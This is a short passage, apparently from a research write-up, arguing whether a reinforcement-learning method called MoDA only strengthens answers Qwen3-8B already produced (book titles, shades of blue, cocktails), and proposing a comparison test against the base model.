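Although MoDA involves far more training, which would normally make the result ambiguous, the book titles and shades of blue almost certainly came from what the model already knew. The reward contained no example answers, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model itself produces. This argument is weaker for invented cocktails, because a long series of small changes could lead a model to kinds of answers it would never have given at the start. An easy test would be to ask the original Qwen3-8B for a list of forty shades of blue, or forty rum cocktails, and count how many of the trained model's answers appear.
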